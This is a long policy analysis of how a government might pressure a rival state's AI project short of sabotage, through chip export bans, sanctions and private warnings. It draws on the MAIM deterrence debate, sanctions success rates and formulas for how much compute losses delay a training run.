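# Coercive measures short of sabotage against a rival state's AI project

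## What counts as coercion short of sabotage

Coercive measures short of sabotage are steps a government takes to press a rival state to stop or slow an artificial intelligence (AI) project without attacking it. The government can warn the rival in private or publish what its intelligence services have learned. It can also blacklist the companies involved, refuse to sell them chips or rent them computing power, withhold power equipment and raw materials, cut off their funding, and press other countries to do the same. In most recent cases the United States has applied such measures to Chinese developers, but China has its own means of coercion, and American projects can also be targets.

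These measures differ from sabotage in that the sender does not break into anyone's computers, damage anything or use force. Some cases are close to the line. Publishing secrets about a project qualifies as short of sabotage, but hacking the developer to get them does not. A cloud company that closes a customer's account is withholding a service, whereas a chipmaker that sends out code to disable chips the customer already owns is doing damage. A government can forbid its own firms to export without using force, but it would need a navy to stop another country's ships.

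### Why a state would act at all

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the argument from which much of this debate starts. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival may gain what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, enough power to dictate terms to everyone else, including nuclear-armed states. If the rival loses control of it, every country is in danger. A government that expects one of these outcomes has a reason to stop the project, even if it does not know which one to expect.

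*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people, as a path to both outcomes. Suppose one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if the copies speed up the field only tenfold, ten years of progress would take one year, and a small lead could become very large before anybody catches up.

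Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will disable a rival's AI project before it can secure a monopoly, and that no government will dare to race openly for one because all can foresee this response. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are vulnerable to hackers and missiles, and burying them is slow and expensive.

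In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. The claims are that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) (about 70%), that China will then attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by six months (about 60%), and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and multiplying them treats the claims as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China's readiness to attack depends on the American response it expects. The estimates also concern attacks, and a government can take milder measures, such as refusing an export licence, on much weaker evidence than it would need for a missile strike.

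### A ladder with no economic rung

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival powers to know each other's escalation ladder, the sequence of responses from mild to severe, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The example they draw has five levels, from the bottom up:

1. Espionage against the developer's workplace communications, staff devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage: theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hidden attacks that degrade training runs, and cyberattacks that make chips fail more often.
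3. Overt sabotage: cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities: large-scale attacks on many data centres, and threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

None of these steps is diplomatic or economic. A government that followed the ladder would go straight from reading the developer's messages to stealing its model. The top rung, threats to other assets, could in principle include economic threats, but Hendrycks and colleagues place it above missile strikes. They discuss export controls in a separate chapter on keeping chips away from terrorists and small pariah states.

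Delaney lists six kinds of direct attack, from cyberattacks on training runs to high-altitude nuclear detonations, and mentions sanctions and export controls only in a footnote, alongside proxy wars, as pressure not directly related to AI. That description suits tariffs or frozen bank accounts, but it fits chip controls poorly because the project runs on chips. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) connect hardware supply more closely to AI development, noting that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. They list this as a vulnerability to sabotage, but a government with authority over a key supplier could block much of the supply by refusing a licence.

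### Red lines and timing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone for long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the main problems in those about the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to detect the crossing, and both sides must know where the line is.

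A recursion might go too fast for anyone to notice and respond. It might also happen gradually. If models speed up AI research a little more each year, no single step justifies an attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can extend its abilities considerably after training. A foreign intelligence service knows even less than they do. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to win inspection rights, but the threat depends on a red line that outsiders cannot monitor without inspections.

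Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. If all else fails, a state can show its rival that it has crossed a line through an early, limited escalation.

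Both sides of the dispute over speed rely on forecasts. The dispute matters more for economic pressure than for sabotage, because a missile can arrive the same day, while a trade restriction works only once the target's stocks run out. If a recursion takes months, a government that waits for one before it cuts off chips has probably waited too long. MIRI's remedy would also have governments act earlier, by moving the red line back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can watch more easily and trade measures can affect.

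### Making a rival stop

Both sides of that exchange speak of deterrence, which is pressure to keep a rival from starting something, but a project that alarms a government has usually started already. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for pressure to make an opponent act, and observed that pressure to make it stop what it is already doing has some of the same character. For example, a government is using deterrence if it announces that it will end chip sales to any country that begins fully automated AI research, and compellence if it ends sales now and promises to resume them once a running project halts.

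A state practising deterrence draws a line and waits, while one practising compellence usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, so it must choose pressure it can sustain for that long. It also has to set a deadline, or the target can put off complying indefinitely, and make a definite demand. "Slow down your AI research" is too vague because it leaves unclear what the slower pace is measured against and which laboratories it covers. Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of ambiguity fails for compellence because, although a vague line may make a rival cautious about approaching it, a developer under sanctions cannot satisfy a demand that nobody has spelled out.

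Schelling gives an example of such pressure from June 1945. French troops under de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and this worked. Cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day, and the harm grows only while the target holds out, so the target has no sudden attack to respond to. But the French army depended entirely on those supplies, the demand was to leave a specific place, and anyone could see whether the troops had gone. A state trying to coerce a rival over an AI project can seldom count on any of these conditions.

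Pressure can work by denial, which takes away what the project needs, or by punishment, which harms its owner in other ways until the owner complies. Withholding the chips for the next training run is denial, while shutting the rival's cars out of a market until the run stops is punishment. MIRI gives economic sanctions as an example of punishment, and notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory, provided it is strong enough. Many economic measures do both. A broad chip ban deprives the project of chips and also hurts ordinary businesses in the country that wanted them.

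Denial is a weak means of persuasion. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses much the same thing by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Similarly, a developer who will get no new chips either way may as well carry on with those it has. The rival therefore has to gain something by complying, such as renewed chip sales or a matching halt by the coercing state. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI work in return for American ones. Unlike punishment, denial can slow the project even if the rival refuses to comply.

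An assurance is a promise that pressure will end if the target complies. A government gives one when it publishes its conditions for renewed chip licences and then grants licences to those who meet them. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the target has to know what behaviour will bring the harm and what will prevent it. This is hard to establish in compellence, because the target cannot check beforehand that the sender will not make a second demand. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the general problem the assurance dilemma. The conclusion of his book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes how the steps coercers take to make their threats credible and severe undermine their promise of restraint. As a result, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of the book, targets often resist because they fear punishment even if they comply.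 *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* attributes the credibility of such promises to the sender's power and its reputation for restraint.

A sender that means to keep its chip ban whatever the rival does is weakening the rival rather than coercing it in this sense. The rival then has good reason to discount any later offer to lift the ban.

### Costly signals

The target can also learn from pressure about the sender's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses, and even war, to get its way. It learns little from words alone, because a government that lacks resolve also has good reason to sound firm. A costly signal is an act that such a government would be less likely to take than a resolute one.

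In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can signal that they are serious about a threat. They can sink costs by spending money up front that they won't get back whatever happens next, as when a government buys up and warehouses the chips its rival had ordered. Or they can tie their own hands by making it harmful to themselves to back down later, as when a president promises voters on television to stop the rival's project and will have to answer to them if it goes ahead.

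A lasting trade restriction is neither purely a sunk cost nor purely a way of tying the sender's hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two other kinds of cost. "Installment costs" are those the sender will incur in future whether or not the target responds. They are the closest match for a chip ban that loses the sender's own firms sales every quarter it lasts. "Reducible costs" are incurred at the outset, but the sender can offset them by carrying out the threat. An example would be a domestic mineral refinery that becomes profitable only once trade with the rival has stopped. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a threat more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Quek stresses that real signals usually mix the kinds. A sender can also stop incurring installment costs, so the target has to guess how long the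 sender's companies and voters will tolerate them.

### What a project needs and who can withhold it

An outsider can apply denial only to things that the project gets from outside. The main inputs differ a good deal in this respect.

| Input | What an outsider can withhold | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | New chips, the machines that make them, rented computing abroad | Chips already in the country, domestic production |
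| Electricity | Imported power equipment and the materials for it | Existing power plants and grids |
| Money | Foreign investment, loans, access to banks | State budgets, domestic savings, the firm's own profits |
| Skilled people | Visas, training, permission for its own citizens to work there | Researchers already at home |
| Data | Private or licensed collections | Public text, domestic data |
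| Other models' outputs | Accounts with the owners of more capable models | Published models, outputs already collected |

Outputs are on the list because of distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a more capable one.

Chips are the most promising target for coercion, and ideas the least. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, which are physical objects that sellers can count and customs officers can stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms and hardware, together with ways of spreading training over many sites, will in time let developers pass today's frontier without big data centres. They are writing about sabotage, which they expect to slow progress without stopping it permanently, but the argument applies equally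 to a chip ban. A reader commenting on Delaney's review estimates that if efficiency improves about threefold a year, a training run that costs a billion dollars now will cost about $4 million in five years.

Harsher options may also only delay a rival's project. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and a game is weak evidence about a war. Still, an official should compare a chip ban with an attack that also only delays the project, because there may be no option that is certain to end it.

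### Whose project it is

The reasoning behind MAIM applies to any pair of rivals, as Delaney says. The same is true of milder pressure, though the instruments depend on the target. The United States could restrict a Chinese project's access to advanced chips, rented computing and dollar finance. An American project depends on Taiwan for chips and on imported materials. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that Chinese nationals would have to be a large fraction of the top researchers in any American national project, and Beijing could press them to return to China.

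It also matters whether a government controls the firm under pressure. Delaney thinks it somewhat accurate to treat China as a single actor, while in the United States many independent companies make the key decisions about AI. Officials in Washington may therefore have no ready means of ordering a halt if a rival demands one. A company could stop its own training run tomorrow, but it cannot bind its competitors or make promises for the state. Private firms are often easier to hurt than a state laboratory, because they have foreign customers and investors to lose, while the laboratory can draw on the treasury.

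Pressure can also change who runs a project. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active part if China attacks American AI development, and sanctions might have a similar but weaker effect. The state applying pressure would then face a national project instead of a commercial one. Even a government that could restrain its companies may choose not to. MIRI suggests that states may let companies press ahead because they fear that any intervention would spoil their chance of winning. Other states will find it hard to tell whether a government is unable to stop its developers or has decided not to.

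## Estimating compliance and delay before acting

Before choosing a measure, an official needs to estimate how likely the rival is to stop and how much longer its project will take if it carries on. The delay estimate matters mainly for denial, such as a chip ban, because punishment doesn't delay the project unless the rival gives in. Political scientists have spent decades counting how often sanctions work, which helps in estimating whether the rival will stop. Estimating the delay takes some arithmetic about compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

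### How often sanctions change a target's policy

The most familiar estimate of how often sanctions succeed, about one time in three, comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). An earlier edition found that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about 34 percent, but in only 24 percent of the cases that began after 1973. The study scores each case by how far the target moved towards the sender's goal and how much the sanctions contributed to that.

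Elliott, one of the study's co-authors, warns in the slides *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that it is difficult to generalise about the cases because their goals range from freeing political prisoners to getting Iraq out of Kuwait. Some senders did not expect to succeed. Hufbauer notes in an essay for Cato Unbound that officials had little hope of changing Chinese policy when President George H. W. Bush imposed mild sanctions after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The study does not count satisfying public opinion at home towards success, so gestures of this kind lower the average.

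The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 percent of the 115 cases. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he concluded that the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the 40, that the target had never made the demanded concession in eight more, and that another six were trade disputes. Elliott disputed the recount in *International Security*, where Pape replied with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

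The 18 cases that involved force account for much of the gap between the two counts. Pape's low figure is more relevant to an official who wants to know whether trade restrictions can replace an attack, because it leaves out cases settled by military force. A historian may still reasonably give sanctions part of the credit for those cases.

Both counts mostly cover sanctions that governments imposed. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) also covers threats that nobody carried out. Its dataset, TIES, has 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 never went beyond a threat. The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success and on how one treats the 388 cases that were still running or had no known outcome.

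| What counts as success | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| The sender achieves more of its goals than the target does | 32.2% | 44% |

These rates are higher than Pape's partly because the disputes are milder. Trade disputes make up 48 percent of the dataset. Another 71 cases are American threats against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court and would not exempt Americans from prosecution. China is the target in only 3.2 percent of cases. An official who uses 40 percent as the chance of stopping a Chinese AI project is therefore relying largely on disputes over issues such as tariffs.

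Targets in TIES gave in 51 percent of the time when several countries acted together and 31 percent of the time when one acted alone, although part of this gap may arise because countries find it easier to agree on demands that the target can accept. Among cases with a known end date, about half ended within a year and three-quarters within 2.7 years, so a project that needs one more year can finish before sanctions of ordinary length have worked.

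### Why the record understates threats

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) offers one explanation for why imposed sanctions look so ineffective. A government that would rather concede than be sanctioned should concede as soon as it hears the threat. One that lets the deadline pass has usually decided that it can withstand the sanctions. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on the targets least likely to give in, a selection effect that makes imposed sanctions unrepresentative of all sanctions threats. Most successes should come before any sanction takes effect.

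The TIES data only partly support Drezner's claim that most successes come at the threat stage. Under the definition of success that includes negotiated settlements, 262 of 576 successes (45 percent) came at that stage. If unknown outcomes count as failures, threats succeeded in about 46 percent of the cases that never went beyond a threat, and imposed sanctions succeeded in about 37 percent. The true figure for threats could be higher, because Morgan and colleagues found their cases by searching news archives, which may miss private threats that worked at once. Drezner's test also covers only sanctions with economic or regulatory goals, where a target can often give way without endangering its security.

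Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for AI. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against countries seeking the bomb a credible threat. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since then sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten governments are considering a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters seven, but the other three want a bomb badly enough to start a programme and continue it under sanctions. Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will count three failures in three cases and miss the seven programmes that the threat prevented.

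*Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher, describes the pattern behind this argument. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so between then and 2014. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan started programmes but then held off because they did not want to damage their ties with Washington. American military protection may explain some of this restraint, since it reduces a country's need for its own bomb. Still, the scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, found the case for sanctions persuasive.

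### Which cases an AI project resembles

A frontier AI project in China or the United States resembles the nuclear programmes that had already started. Its owner has paid for the data centres and expects to lose a great deal by stopping. Neither country depends on the other for protection the way South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States.

Rivalry also reduces compliance. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that targets concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the sender. Conceding strengthens an opponent they expect to face again and may invite further demands. Beijing and Washington both have reason to think this way about AI.

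Nobody has a base rate for AI projects, and the nuclear parallel is imperfect because an AI developer can stop one line of research and keep a profitable business, while a country that gives up a bomb programme keeps little of value from it. Even so, an official estimating the chance that a rival will halt a running project should start well below one in three, closer to Pape's few percent.

Compliance should be more likely when the demand concerns steps the rival has not yet taken, such as handing all of its research over to AI systems, because a demand not to start is deterrence. It should also be more likely from countries and companies that depend on the sender. But when the target is the project itself, most of the value of an economic measure probably comes from how long it delays the project.

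### The arithmetic of delay

If the developer's methods stay the same, a training run that takes time T at full compute takes T/(1−f) when the developer loses a share f of its compute. A one-year run would take 16 months if the developer lost a quarter of its compute, two years if it lost half, and ten years if it lost nine-tenths.

Methods do improve, though, and a developer can reach the same result with less compute each year. Let a be the factor by which efficiency improves annually, and let W be the work left, measured in years at full compute with today's methods. After t years each chip does a^t times as much useful work as it does now, so a project with a share 1−f of its compute works at the rate (1−f)·a^t. Adding this up from today to time t gives (1−f)·(a^t − 1)/ln a, where ln is the natural logarithm. The project is finished when the total equals W, which happens after

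t = ln(1 + W·ln a/(1−f)) / ln a years.

A project with one year of work left at its current pace (W = 1), whose methods improve threefold a year (a = 3), needs about 8.1 months to finish with all its compute. If it loses half its compute (f = 0.5), it needs 12.7 months, a delay of 4.6 months. If its methods did not improve, the same loss would delay it by 12 months.

The delay also has an upper limit, which the first calculation does not show. For a project with a great deal of work left, the delay approaches ln(1/(1−f))/ln a years, the time that better methods need to make up for the missing chips. With a = 3, this is about 7.6 months for the loss of half the compute and about 25 months for the loss of nine-tenths. On these assumptions, a single cut cannot delay the project by more than this, however distant the goal.

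### How fast methods improve

The answer depends on the value of *a*, which nobody knows well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 in a calculation it calls conservative, and also mentions an estimate of about 6 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). That paper looks for later models that match the abilities of earlier ones with less compute, and its results vary widely between comparisons.

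Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates and arrives at about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. They disagree partly because they measure different things:

- The compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which researchers inferred from the falling prices of openly available models, fell about 3.2-fold a year.
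- The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.7 a year.
- The compute needed to train a model that classifies images halved every nine months, a factor of about 2.5.
- Innovations that help models of any size equally brought a gain of only 2.6-fold over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, or about 9 percent a year.

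Tadepalli gives the running-cost estimate half the weight because he wants to know how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. An official estimating the delay to a training run would give more weight to the training figures, but the change matters little here because the running-cost figure and the two main training figures are fairly close.

The table shows what the formula gives for a project with one year of work left.

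| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Time needed at full compute | Delay if half is lost | Delay if nine-tenths is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 108 months |
| 1.5-fold | 10.1 months | 7.5 months | 38 months |
| 2.5-fold | 8.5 months | 5.1 months | 22 months |
| 3-fold | 8.1 months | 4.6 months | 19 months |
| 6-fold | 6.9 months | 3.3 months | 13 months |

If a is between 2.5 and 6, losing half the compute delays the project by about three to five months. A government would have to remove nearly all the compute to delay the project by even one or two years. Reported delays at the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot are one way to check such estimates.

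### Why the delay may be longer or shorter

The formula assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace however few chips the developer has. This overstates the developer's progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) both model research speed as proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. By the same rule, a laboratory that loses half its compute does research at about 71 percent of its former pace. If this applies to efficiency gains, the delay in the worked example rises from 4.6 months to 6.4. If research slows in full proportion to compute, the delay is 8.1 months.

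*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties better methods most closely to compute. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In the paper's model, better methods come only from compute spent on experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With those forecasts, the model predicts that systems able to do a month-long task with a 50% success rate will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

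The evidence for the model is thin, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They checked one of its predictions on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rises with training compute roughly as they expected. This does not show that experiments need compute more than they need good researchers. The model also assumes that AI systems will not improve their own methods quickly without more chips. That case matters a great deal here, and Tadepalli treats it as a real possibility. In his simulations, progress kept accelerating on a fixed stock of compute in 49 percent of draws, although he warns that this share is not a probability. If this happened, *a* would itself grow, and the delays in the table would be unreliable.

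A laboratory with little compute may also benefit less from the methods it already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most gains in efficiency come from changes that help at large scale, above all the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An earlier study estimated the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs it may have been only about 20-fold. A developer that loses half of a frontier-sized fleet can still train at a far larger scale than that, so the effect should be mild unless the cut is very deep.

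Other considerations point to a shorter delay. A laboratory under pressure needs few chips to learn what worked elsewhere, because it can read its competitors' papers and copy their published models. It can also move compute from serving customers to research. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer spends half its compute on improving its models, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. If it lost 45 percent of its chips, it could keep all its research going by turning its customers away. A private firm can seldom afford to lose that income for long, but a state-backed project might. The f in the formula should therefore be the share of compute that the project loses, which can be much smaller than the share the company loses.

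### Removing chips in use and stopping new ones

So far we have assumed that the sender removes a fixed share of the rival's compute. Short of sabotage, it can do this immediately only where it or a partner controls the machines, for example by closing the rival's accounts at a foreign data centre. An export ban leaves the developer with all the chips it already has but stops it from adding more.

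Compute grows fast enough to make this difference large. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year. *From AGI to ASI* gives a similar rate of about 3.75-fold a year, based on annual growth of about 2.5-fold in hardware spending and 1.5-fold in compute per dollar. A developer might have 100 units of compute today and plan to double that every six months. One sender removes half the developer's chips now but lets deliveries continue in proportion, while another leaves the chips in place but stops all deliveries.

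| Months from now | Planned compute | Half removed, deliveries continue | Nothing removed, deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 18 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

If a developer plans to double its compute every six months, removing half its chips immediately puts it six months behind, and that delay doesn't grow. Stopping deliveries has no effect on the first day, but it leaves the developer with half its planned compute after six months and one-eighth after 18 months.

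Whether removing half the chips or stopping deliveries causes the longer delay depends on how far away the goal is. If methods stay fixed, a project that needs a year of work from today's fleet would finish in about 7.5 months with its planned growth, and either measure would add roughly four months. A project that needs four years of work from today's fleet would finish in about 16 months. Removing half the chips would add about five months to that, and stopping deliveries would add nearly 32. If methods also improve threefold a year, these delays shrink to about three months for removing chips and seven for stopping deliveries.

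Stopping deliveries may also do more harm to research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the pace of improvement drops after a one-off loss of compute but recovers as long as the remaining stock keeps growing quickly. If the stock stops growing, improvement keeps slowing. The seven-month figure doesn't include this continuing slowdown, so it is probably too low for a complete halt in deliveries.

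A complete halt, however, is hard to arrange and harder to maintain. The developer may have chips in storage, smugglers may bring in more, and its own country may learn to make them. The nuclear record also gives some reason for caution. R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 21 programmes to build centrifuges, which enrich uranium. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he concluded that governments rely too much on export controls and are wrong to think that most countries need imported equipment to develop a bomb. Advanced chips are much harder to make than basic centrifuges, so controls on them should work for longer. But in the example above, if domestic industry supplied even a quarter of the planned additions, the developer would have 275 units after 18 months instead of 100.

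## Private warnings and back-channel demands

A government can tell a rival to stop its AI project before taking anything away from the project. It might send an envoy, have its ambassador hand over an unsigned note, or pass word through someone both sides trust. A warning takes less effort than any other measure and is the easiest to withdraw. But it leaves the project with all its computer chips, so it causes a delay only if the rival agrees.

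### Writing a demand the rival can meet

A private demand has to settle what must stop, by when, how the rival will prove it, what follows a refusal and what the rival gets in return. Suppose Washington learns that a Chinese developer is preparing a very large training run and handing more of its research to AI systems. An American envoy might take these terms to Beijing:

| Part of the demand | Possible wording | Weak point |
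|---|---|---|
| What must stop | The developer uses no more than 10^27 operations to train any model, and pauses automated AI research | Both halves need definitions |
| By when | Within 30 days, for six months | The run may finish while the two sides haggle |
| Proof | American inspectors visit the data centre and read its computing logs | The work can move elsewhere, and inspectors would see secrets |
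| After a refusal | Washington ends licensed chip sales | This hurts only if the developer still wants the chips |
| In return | Chip sales continue, and an American developer accepts the same cap | Washington must be able to bind that developer |

The cap on training is the easier half to check, because computing takes machines and electricity. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at about 40 percent of peak speed, would need nine to ten months to perform 10^27 operations. An outsider who can count the chips can work out the most computing the developer could have done. But a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers.

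The developer can also obey the wording of the cap and still improve its model. It might stop the main training run just below the limit and continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It might use other models to produce better training data and leave that computing out of the total. The envoy has to say whether the cap covers each of these methods, and new ones may appear before the six months are over.

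"Automated AI research" is even harder to define. Engineers already use AI to write code, so a ban on all such help would stop ordinary work. If the rival state demands that a person approve every experiment, one engineer can approve 300 a day without reading them. Outsiders also cannot see whether the automation has stopped, because the only evidence is in the developer's own records.

A demand to halt all large-scale training would be easier to word and to verify, since whole data centres would go idle, but much harder for a rival to accept. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the general problem: a coercer wants the largest concession it can get without a war, but larger demands make war more likely. For a coercer that threatens only trade restrictions, the risk is instead a flat refusal. AI makes the choice harder because outsiders have the most trouble verifying compliance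 with the modest demands that a rival might accept.

### Why secrecy can help

A public threat makes it harder for the sender to back down, because leaders who do so in public are often punished for it at home, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, models a crisis in which the target's leader faces this penalty as well as the sender's. He finds that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, even though the target has less reason to believe it, because secrecy protects the leader who gives way.

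To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival's leaders would lose 40 points by halting a project and 100 if the threatened punishment were carried out. They think there is an 80 percent chance that the sender will carry out a public threat, but only a 50 percent chance for a private one. By defying the threat, they would therefore lose an average of 80 points if it is public and 50 if it is private. If yielding in public would lose them another 45 points through humiliation, they would lose 85 in total by yielding to the public threat, so they will defy it. They would lose only 40 by yielding to the private threat, so they will accept it. If they thought the chance of the sender carrying out the private threat was only 30 percent, they would defy that as well.

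Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately let the British government know that he would enforce the American line with troops if a joint tribunal failed to support it. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the Americans, and the British government could present the result as a legal ruling.

An AI developer has an even easier excuse, since models are often released late. A Chinese laboratory could blame a six-month pause on technical trouble or extra safety tests, and few people outside the government would know the real reason. A visit by American inspectors would be much harder to explain, so the measures that make a deal verifiable also make it harder to keep secret.

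### What stands behind private words

A private warning proves little by itself, so the target needs some reason to take it seriously, such as the sender's reputation. Summarizing earlier research in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2024) credits Anne Sartori with the argument that states have reason not to bluff because they need others to believe them in later disputes.

Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, adds that a threat can damage the rest of a relationship. The target may conclude that the sender is hostile and respond, for instance, by hoarding chips and looking for other suppliers. A government that cares little about the issue would rather avoid this, so the threat itself is some evidence that the sender cares. The argument works best between states that still have a relationship to lose. China and the United States trade a great deal and their leaders meet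 often, so a serious private threat would put some of that at risk. But Beijing already expects American pressure on its AI industry and may see one more warning as routine.

### What the Berlin documents show

Evidence on how governments read such messages is rare because the messages are secret. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to push the Western powers out of West Berlin. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, reports from an American monitoring service covered their public statements, and White House papers contained American leaders' assessments.

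The researchers read a sample of passages and marked those that expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on the sample to classify the rest, and used reports in *The New York Times* to identify Soviet actions. They then compared how each kind of signal related, week by week, to the number of White House documents that described the Soviet Union as resolved to fight.

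Katagiri and Min's preprint *Public and Private Signals* estimates that actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements, and that public statements had almost none. When private statements from all speakers were counted, one had about an eighth of the effect of an action, but a private threat from a high-ranking Soviet official had slightly more than half. A government that wants its private warning to register should therefore have a senior official deliver it.

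Min's explanation is that officials cannot keep up with everything a rival says in public, and much of it is meant for other listeners. Private messages are rarer and have one intended reader. However, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, found that both kinds of threat made respondents more likely to expect a country to stand firm, and that public threats had a slightly larger effect. But the respondents did not have to pick out one threat from thousands of messages, as the White House did.

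The Berlin study relies on timing as evidence that Soviet threats influenced American leaders. A tense week could have produced both the threats and the leaders' worry, although the statistical analysis controls for Soviet actions. The study also measures American leaders' beliefs, not their concessions. Although they took Khrushchev's private threats seriously, they kept their troops in West Berlin.

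### South Korea and Taiwan

American demands over nuclear work in the 1970s and 1980s show that private pressure can succeed. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could separate plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel.

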